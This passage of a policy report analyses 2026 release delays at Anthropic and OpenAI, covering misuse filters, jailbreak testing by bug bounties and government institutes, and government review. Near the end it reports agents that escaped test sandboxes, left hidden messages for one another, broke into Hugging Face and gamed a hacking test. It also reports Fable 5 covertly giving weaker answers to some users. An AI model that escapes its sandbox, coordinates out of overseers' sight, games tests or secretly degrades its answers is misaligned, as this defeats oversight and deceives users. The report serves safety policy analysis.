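The same announcement is some evidence for Karnofsky's claim that assessors can be more honest when a finding does not force the company to stop. Anthropic declared the threshold met without waiting for a model that had clearly crossed it. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons to be open, so the new policy may not be the reason for the declaration.

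### Whether one company should pause alone

Supporters of a unilateral pause argue that a company that gives up large profits sends a believable warning, which governments might act on. Anthropic's main objection is that other developers would continue. The least careful would then set the pace, while the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

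Karnofsky believed some companies not far behind Anthropic would see a pause by it as an opportunity. He also thought Anthropic would look alarmist, because it could not yet prove that its models were dangerous. In his view, a company in the lead is more persuasive when it proposes that everyone slow down. He accepted that pausing alone might be right in some circumstances, but doubted that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

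Both arguments depend on guesses about how competitors and governments would behave. Anthropic's objection is strongest against a pause of several years, during which it could lose its place among the leading developers, and much weaker against a delay of a few weeks.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI also feared that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks since 2023 would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything adequate in return. On balance, GovAI still preferred companies to be honest about their limits rather than make promises they would not keep.

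### The delays of November 2026

Anthropic soon slowed down without waiting for its competitors. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training, the initial and usually largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns and that no incident had prompted it. The delay was at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

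Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

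These delays suggest that engineers can hold up a release even when no rule clearly requires it. The July policy did require classifiers as robust as those of 2025, but Amodei appealed to a higher standard for more capable models. He called the delays costly, which makes it less likely that safety was a pretext. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that its shares rose on the news. The announcement may therefore have helped Anthropic even if the delays did not.

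### When the model will be finished first

Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against theft by governments, but it has not made this protection a condition of its own releases. Executives therefore do not need a waiver to launch without it, and an engineer working on the protection can no longer object that the company has failed to meet a release condition.

The engineer can still propose a smaller goal for the roadmap, with a date and a result that others can check. Karnofsky expected embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to make people take such goals seriously. He conceded that these incentives are weaker than the threat of having to stop training, and that nobody yet knows whether they will be enough.

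If the engineer can get the missing protection described in the risk report, executives have to explain why they are going ahead without it, and at least 200 colleagues can read the full explanation. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and more than one person can receive those reports. These channels are most useful when Anthropic has broken a specific promise or described its protections inaccurately. An employee who simply thinks the remaining risk is too high has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, or hope that the Trust asks for an outside review.

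Restrictions on use may be easier to get agreement on than a long delay. In November, Anthropic limited employees' access to a model while it improved the controls, and it could do the same for a model whose weights are not yet secure against theft by governments. Someone could still steal the weights, but fewer people and computers would need access to them.

An engineer whose safeguards need several more years of work will probably have more influence by identifying a part that needs six more weeks than by repeating that the whole system is not ready. Executives might wait six weeks for a clear improvement. The engineer should also check that the risk report describes the unfinished part, or colleagues may assume the model is better protected than it is.

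## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026: limited release while safeguards were built

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said that only selected organisations would get it, although six weeks earlier it had dropped its promise to hold back models at the highest thresholds. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic did not yet have filters that could stop the public from using it for attacks. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability with such filters, to everyone.

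### What Mythos Preview could do

Before the announcement, Anthropic's staff spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to search widely used software for vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker can use to break in or cause damage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

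An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic's testers were most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks, and that this was one of the main reasons for restricting the release. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to exploit known flaws in an old version of Firefox with some of its defences removed. Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to the public later that spring.

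Outside tests gave broadly similar results. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up from earlier ones, especially in multi-stage simulated attacks. The simulated networks were weakly secured and undefended, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stressed that the model could not reliably attack well-protected ones. In May, a newer version completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and one on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

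### A restriction that no policy required

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the decision to limit the model's release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic assessed biological and chemical weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It evaluated hacking separately.

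Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, that sorts models into two levels of hacking risk. In June the company placed Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, in the lower level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the extra protections against hacking as voluntary, added because the model had performed so strongly. Anthropic restricted its model without a written requirement to do so, whereas OpenAI had one for GPT-5.3-Codex and decided that it did not apply.

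In the April announcement, Anthropic said that before a wider release it needed to make progress on safeguards, for cybersecurity and other risks, that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to launch these safeguards with a less dangerous Opus model and improve them there. This condition worked as an informal release gate and gave engineers a public goal, but Anthropic published no pass mark or date. Executives could have relaxed the condition at any time without a waiver.

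The Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deployed a much more capable model. Anthropic published one on 7 April, but *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was too late because many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. The objection depends on whether early access for partners counts as public deployment, a question that matters more as companies give unreleased models to more outsiders.

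### Access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic distributed the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Its eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and the number had grown to about 200 by early June, according to Digital Applied (2026). By 22 May, the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*).

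Participants could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use with probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes were designed to detect clearly forbidden work, such as making computer worms, and work that could help either attackers or defenders, such as writing exploits. The probes did not block anything, because defenders often need the same help as attackers. Because Anthropic relied on choosing trustworthy users, it could start the programme before it had a filter accurate enough for the public.

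### Building and attacking the filters

Anthropic tried its safeguards on public models first, as it had with the ASL-3 classifiers before Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had no filter that blocked hacking requests, but Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did. For Fable 5, engineers built a stricter, two-stage version. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the exchange. The engineers trained the system on forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers. They focused on long tasks in which a model takes many steps by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible.

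Several groups then tried to break the filters. Some attacked Fable 5 itself and others a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar protections.

| Attackers | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 version | About 100,000 attempts; no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 attempts, none successful |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 version | One method of exploiting a Firefox flaw, which took five days to adapt to the final filters, and jailbreaks for some simpler tasks |
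| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single questions within hours; partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% on the public Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |

The bounty results make the safeguards look stronger than they were, because participants could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filter blocked them. The automated attacker could return to an earlier point, and its lower success rate against Fable 5 is good evidence that the model was harder to misuse than Anthropic's earlier public models. Some of the improvement, however, probably came from blocking more kinds of request.

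When Fable 5 launched, the UK institute was still testing it and working on changes that might make its attack succeed on complete tasks. Anthropic said it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised to repair them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. The institute had made real progress on its attack in about that time. Anthropic's engineers might reasonably have judged this good enough, but the company stated its expectation only in the document that reported the results, as it had with ASL-3.

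### How Fable 5 handles a flagged request

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which came without the filters on hacking. Everyone else got Fable 5. When its filters flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Customers who built the model into their own software received a refusal for flagged requests unless they had arranged for another model to answer. Anthropic's 2025 policy had listed this kind of switch between models as an interim measure for when safeguards were late.

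In one set of hacking tests, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model could do some of the work before it had to stop. Anthropic still concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, because the two models performed about equally well across the hacking tests.

The biology filter was much cruder. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model because Anthropic did not yet have a filter that could reliably separate dangerous research from ordinary biology. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel biological weapons, but called this judgement far less clear than for earlier models, and it was no longer sure that its older, narrower classifiers were enough. In one exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease.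 Two of the three teams without plant disease specialists did better than all three teams with them.

Anthropic's launch announcement said that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even with overly broad safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". Requiring an accurate biology filter would therefore have held up the release, and Anthropic avoided that delay by launching with an inaccurate one. Anthropic was estimating the effect of its own decision, but the estimate is plausible because the improved filter arrived about two months after the launch.

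### Complaints and later tuning

Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that should have been blocked, and the rate would vary widely between users, since a biologist would meet the biology filter constantly and a programmer might never notice it. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some harmless requests at first. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined the company, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

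On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). If Anthropic understood the reason correctly, the government acted on a much smaller failure than the universal jailbreak Anthropic's engineers were mainly trying to prevent.

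On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a more precise biology filter. Engineers had rewritten the rules that defined harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new filter cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now get answers about symptoms or laboratory results, but the filter still caught requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers needed special access.

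For other users, Anthropic changed both the model and the filter. Claude Opus 5 switched to a weaker model less often for cybersecurity, and it never switched for biology because Anthropic considered it less dangerous there than Fable 5 (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*). In October, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access and placed Glasswing members at the specialised level.

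### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models, including work such as designing AI chips or the systems used to train large models. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the original safety report disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to these requests without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

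Anthropic's safety argument was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the same restriction could both reduce a risk and protect Anthropic's business. One heading in the safety report refers to "competitive use safeguards".

Hiding the restriction may have made it harder to evade, because people who see a refusal can rephrase the request until it works, but they may not realise that a filter caused a poor answer. However, an honest researcher could also build on an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the case that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify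 monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research.

Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would now go to an Opus model, as they did in biology. A spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the new version might block more harmless requests at first. Anthropic changed the design after customers and researchers objected to how it had treated them, and nobody had discovered anything new about the danger in that time. Engineers can test how often a filter catches the right requests, but whether to deceive users about it is a decision about the company's relationship with its customers.

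### Other explanations for the restriction

Several motives besides danger could explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and the most serious alternative is computing cost. Once partners' free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge them $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Even when it released Fable 5, Anthropic worried about capacity and planned to include the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks at first. It might have struggled to serve the more expensive Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

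A shortage of computers does not explain the form of the restriction, though. Anthropic could have rationed Mythos Preview by selling it to anyone at a high price. Instead, it vetted organisations, limited them to defensive work and promised up to $100 million in free usage, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at the planned price. Limited capacity may have made a restricted release easier to choose, but it gave Anthropic no reason to insist on defensive work.

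Restricting the model as too dangerous to sell also brought Anthropic publicity, and the company filed confidentially to go public about a week before it released Fable 5. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a draft post warning of the model's hacking abilities had leaked before the April announcement. The leak shows that the warning was not a last-minute excuse, but it doesn't show whether the motive was concern or marketing, because the draft was meant for the public. The independent tests are more useful, and The Decoder thought they at least partly supported the restriction. The developer Willison found the security risks credible and thought that giving defenders extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

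The programme gave its partners an advantage, since security companies in it could use a tool that most of their competitors could not buy. The stated purpose, however, was to give some defenders a head start, and repairs to shared software also protected people outside the programme. A wish to favour allies is a weak explanation for the limited release, because the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI.

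The model's danger explains more about the release than any other factor, including the choice of partners, the monitoring and the wider release once filters existed. Anthropic says it chose the limited release because of what its testers found, which suggests that the testers had influence over the terms. The extent of that influence is uncertain because Anthropic has not published what kind of release its executives had planned before they saw the results.

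### Earning and learning before the safeguard is finished

A limited release reduces the revenue a company loses by waiting for its engineers to finish safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a full launch would earn $10 million a week and a safety filter needs nine more weeks, so waiting would cost the company $90 million. If selected customers pay $3 million a week in the meantime, the cost falls to $63 million. Executives then have less reason to overrule the engineers and launch early, but also less reason to give them more staff, because finishing a week sooner is worth $7 million instead of $10 million.

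Launching with a crude filter reduces that incentive further. If the filter drives away 5% of revenue, replacing it a week earlier is worth only $500,000. Anthropic still improved its biology filter within two months, partly because it wanted scientists as customers. But once a crude filter is in place, complaints push engineers to let more through. Each change needs a new judgement about readiness, and outsiders scrutinize these changes less than a launch. In August, Anthropic published how far interventions had fallen but gave no figure for how well the narrower filter resisted attack.

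Anthropic also learned while it waited, because real users and attackers tested its filters on the Opus models before it relied on those filters for Fable 5. From June, it required all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' data, to be kept for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and wrongly blocked requests. It would have had less of this evidence if it had simply postponed the launch. OpenAI made a larger sacrifice later in 2026, when it slowed development of its Astra model over similar concerns (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

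A limited release still leaves the weights exposed to theft. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it thought a determined and well-resourced government would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe such governments were making this a priority.

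## GPT-5.6, 2026: a launch postponed at the government's request

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, to about 20 companies that the US government had approved. OpenAI had wanted a public launch but held back because officials asked it to, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. OpenAI released the models to the public thirteen days later, on 9 July. It kept testing and repairing its safeguards in the meantime, so the government, the safeguard work or both could have been holding up the launch.

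### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. In its first section, he credited American success in AI partly to the government's refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". He then told federal agencies to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

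The agencies also had to design a voluntary process through which developers could find out whether a model was covered, give the government early access, and choose the first outside users together with officials. Taft, another law firm, quotes a clause in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing. Many news reports described the early access as lasting up to 30 days before public release. Both law firms describe it as up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the government would get access earlier than those reports suggested.

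The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that agencies had 60 days to set up the system. GPT-5.6 was ready for its first users before that deadline, and officials reviewed it without an agreed procedure.

### From briefings to a restricted preview

OpenAI had been showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do for about a month before the preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company did not expect limits as strict as government approval of every customer.

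Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, made the request. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted all the relevant parts of the government to test and approve it. According to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, Lutnick warned Altman not to release it without that approval. The next day, Altman told staff in a memo that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", The Information reported.

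OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers and received feedback on it. Its executives said they could not share how the White House made these decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI objected in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits because it considered them the strongest path to a wide release within weeks.

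On 7 July, a source told Axios that the government had approved the launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, had run further tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the public launch that night. A White House official denied that the government had given approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

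The official described the order's text correctly, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an instruction. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls against Fable 5, and Anthropic had withdrawn the model from all its customers. OpenAI would have risked the same treatment if its executives had ignored Lutnick.

### What OpenAI had concluded by June

When the preview began, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that its safeguards were its most robust yet and that it had built them to deliver the models "safely and at scale, around the world". It treated all three models as High in cybersecurity and biology, and none as Critical. For the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, it had added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. If these detect a possible problem, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether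 to block it.

Engineers had also fixed the safeguards to stop the strongest jailbreak they had found themselves. They used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the strongest one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under this jailbreak, almost as many as without one. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after further fixes.

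The formal conclusion was narrower than the introduction. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and OpenAI determined that the safeguards were sufficient "for the preview period". The group may have judged only the release under review, which by then was a preview, or it may have wanted more evidence before a public launch. The announcement gives the second reading some support, because OpenAI wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a "phased release".

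OpenAI therefore had not publicly declared GPT-5.6 ready for everyone when it agreed to wait. Its executives probably thought the model was nearly ready, since they planned a general release within weeks and attributed the restriction to the government.

### What changed before the public launch

On launch day, OpenAI published a second safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which called the safeguards sufficient for general availability. Comparing the two reports gives some idea of what engineers did during the wait.

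| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Release the safeguards were sufficient for | Preview | General availability |
| Hard cybersecurity examples flagged, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Dangerous cybersecurity prompts flagged | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Dangerous cybersecurity answers flagged | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Hard biology examples flagged, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Results of outside attacks on the safeguards | Not included | Universal jailbreaks found; OpenAI worked to repair those reported |

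The monitoring system scored about the same on OpenAI's fixed tests. Those tests do not measure resistance to people who keep changing their attack, but the July report added two sections on outside testers who did that. Four private organisations began attacking the safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month, so their work ran into the preview. OpenAI let them see the reasoning of the model that decides what to block, which real attackers could not see. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards in response to their findings, and reported that it had dealt with all of them before launch.

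The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI also added an item to its list of the most important things to know about the models, saying that it was taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's safeguards now blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. If they blocked a harmless request, the user could retry it on a weaker model. In June, the company had said it would use feedback from the preview to reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. By July it was accepting more unnecessary blocks, which suggests that something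 it learned in between made it more cautious. However, the tenfold figure compares GPT-5.6 with older models, so it does not measure how much of the increase came during the preview.

The July report mentions additional steps to restrict access by high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries. These steps fit the government's worry about foreign attackers, but OpenAI did not attribute them to officials. Altman said that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration and that the government was looking for potential problems, but he did not describe the changes (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

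### Whether the launch was waiting for engineers

GPT-5.6 differs from the earlier cases because the government could delay the launch. If the safeguards were ready in June, they were necessary for the release, but finishing them sooner would not have brought it forward. If government testers found faults and would not agree to a launch until engineers fixed them, the launch date did depend on safeguard readiness.

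The timing suggests that the government, rather than a technical problem, held up the launch. OpenAI announced the launch on the day news of the go-ahead emerged, as we would expect if it had little work left and was waiting for consent. The launch also came exactly two weeks after Altman told staff that he hoped for a general release in a couple of weeks. A serious fault would probably have delayed the release beyond that, unless engineers fixed it quickly.

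OpenAI's earlier behaviour suggests that it would have launched GPT-5.6 in June if nobody had objected. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, although the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak in six hours (Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). It had also launched GPT-5.3-Codex with six known jailbreaks still to fix. In July it launched GPT-5.6 despite the problems outsiders had found, while the institute still expected to find more.

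The government's second reported reason for the delay also had little to do with the engineers. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. A better filter might make that head start less important, but finishing the filter early would not shorten the time the agencies needed.

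The government's request probably set the release date, and the engineers used the extra two weeks to make the public release safer than it would have been in June. This is weak evidence of the engineers' own leverage, because no OpenAI employee is known to have asked for the delay or to have judged the safeguards inadequate without it. The public record does not include what the Commerce Department's testers found. If they reported a fault and made its repair a condition of release, the engineers' work mattered more than it appears from that record.

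### A gate without a published standard

Officials had some technical grounds for treating GPT-5.6 like Mythos. The UK institute found that Sol completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5 and, in May, six of ten for a version of Mythos. But Irregular found Sol only about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 or slightly better, and the government had not restricted GPT-5.5. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to a difference between the models or had changed their views after the dispute with Anthropic.

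Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that arbitrary and unexplained use of export controls would lead companies to hold back new models. He pointed out that every model will have vulnerabilities that need patching, as all software does. When the government does not explain its decisions, a developer's engineers cannot work towards the standard it expects. A release requirement also puts less pressure on developers to finish safeguards, because executives deciding how many people to assign to one cannot know whether finishing it will satisfy the government.

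But OpenAI was judging its own product, and outsiders were breaking its safeguards within hours. A reviewer that can delay a launch gives the company a reason to fix such faults first, and the government may know about threats that the company does not. Officials could publish the conditions they apply, apart from classified details, without losing these advantages. Altman accepted government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

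### GovAI's count of late releases

Individual cases cannot show how often launches are delayed for a given reason. The best available count is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compares access in the EU and the UK with access in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason when a model arrived later or not at all.

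They found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% and 15%. There were 68 cases in total, apparently with the two markets counted separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 releases are about 41 and 26. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56 cases, or 82%. Nine had other main causes, including shortages of computing power, missing language support and products that were not ready.

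*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributed most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and especially to its rules on training models with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the EU's newer AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

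Delays became less common, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. Some models, including Mythos, went only to selected organisations. The researchers suggested that American national security concerns might now limit European access more than regulation does. Such concerns also delayed GPT-5.6, which came after the period they studied.

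For the question of safeguards, the study's method has an important limitation. It measures each delay against the American release:

recorded delay = European release date − US release date

Misuse filters usually have to be ready before a model launches anywhere, so the study's comparison between countries misses most of the delays they cause. For example, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss everywhere by about three weeks, but the study would record no delay if Europeans could download it on the same day as Americans. This makes the study better at detecting the effects of regulation, because once a company has launched a model in the United States, an unfinished filter is a less likely reason for keeping it out of Europe.

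Public explanations are also an imperfect guide to causes. A company that wants looser data protection rules has a reason to blame them, and one that is short of computers may prefer not to admit it. The researchers called their attributions tentative and recognised that regulation might not be the only cause in the 56 cases. The study has not been formally peer reviewed. It supports the claim that regulation explains most of the gap between American and European releases, but not the claim that unfinished safeguards rarely delay a launch. To count those delays, researchers would need companies' internal launch dates and their recorded reasons for changing them.

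## OpenAI's Astra, 2026: development and release slowed while security was rebuilt

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, a few weeks later than planned. The government had asked the company to hold back GPT-5.6, but OpenAI chose this delay itself. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. (An agent is a copy of a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line.) Then, in early August, OpenAI found that Astra might be its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

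The delay affected researchers' experiments and tests, the training of new models, and the public launch. They stopped at different times and restarted under different conditions.

### How the agents escaped

OpenAI runs many of its tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's code can reach. For some tasks the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package service that was connected to the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that in May, agents in training runs discovered they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory. They also found a way to make it send internet requests for them.

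An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory, and the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Security staff blocked one route of attack, rebuilt the service and let cybersecurity tests resume. By 8 July, agents had built a new message board and reached the internet again.

Many of them were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents stuck on impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research researcher later studied the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and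 files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring program worked. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, a day after the new message board appeared.

On 19 July, agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Staff investigated after a security alert and began stopping the tests. The next day, they connected the activity to Hugging Face.

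OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. The company had concentrated on training runs and its employees' coding agents, which it considered riskier. OpenAI later ran its newer monitoring system on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's filters had a similar gap in coverage in 2025. The team that noticed the odd behaviour in May had useful evidence, but no one stopped the tests in response to the warning.

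### Dates of the two slowdowns

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the intrusion, starts stopping tests and publicly discloses its role |
| After the incident | OpenAI suspends risky research workloads and halts some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week halt and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
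| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 20 September | Another model reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses its most advanced training |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes that training |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes rules covering research, internal use and release |

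OpenAI first suspended, with immediate effect, all jobs on its research computers, such as experiments and tests, in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then examined each job separately to decide whether it could resume. After 7 August it also paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter controls, and on 18 August a significant number were still paused.

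The two-week halt applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. It covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI says the halt followed the Hugging Face incident but has not given its exact dates.

OpenAI held back larger runs for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), these runs were for future versions of Astra, so holding the large run that restarted on 28 August mainly delayed Astra's successors. OpenAI could have launched Astra in September even if that run had still been on hold. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting when OpenAI declared Astra ready.

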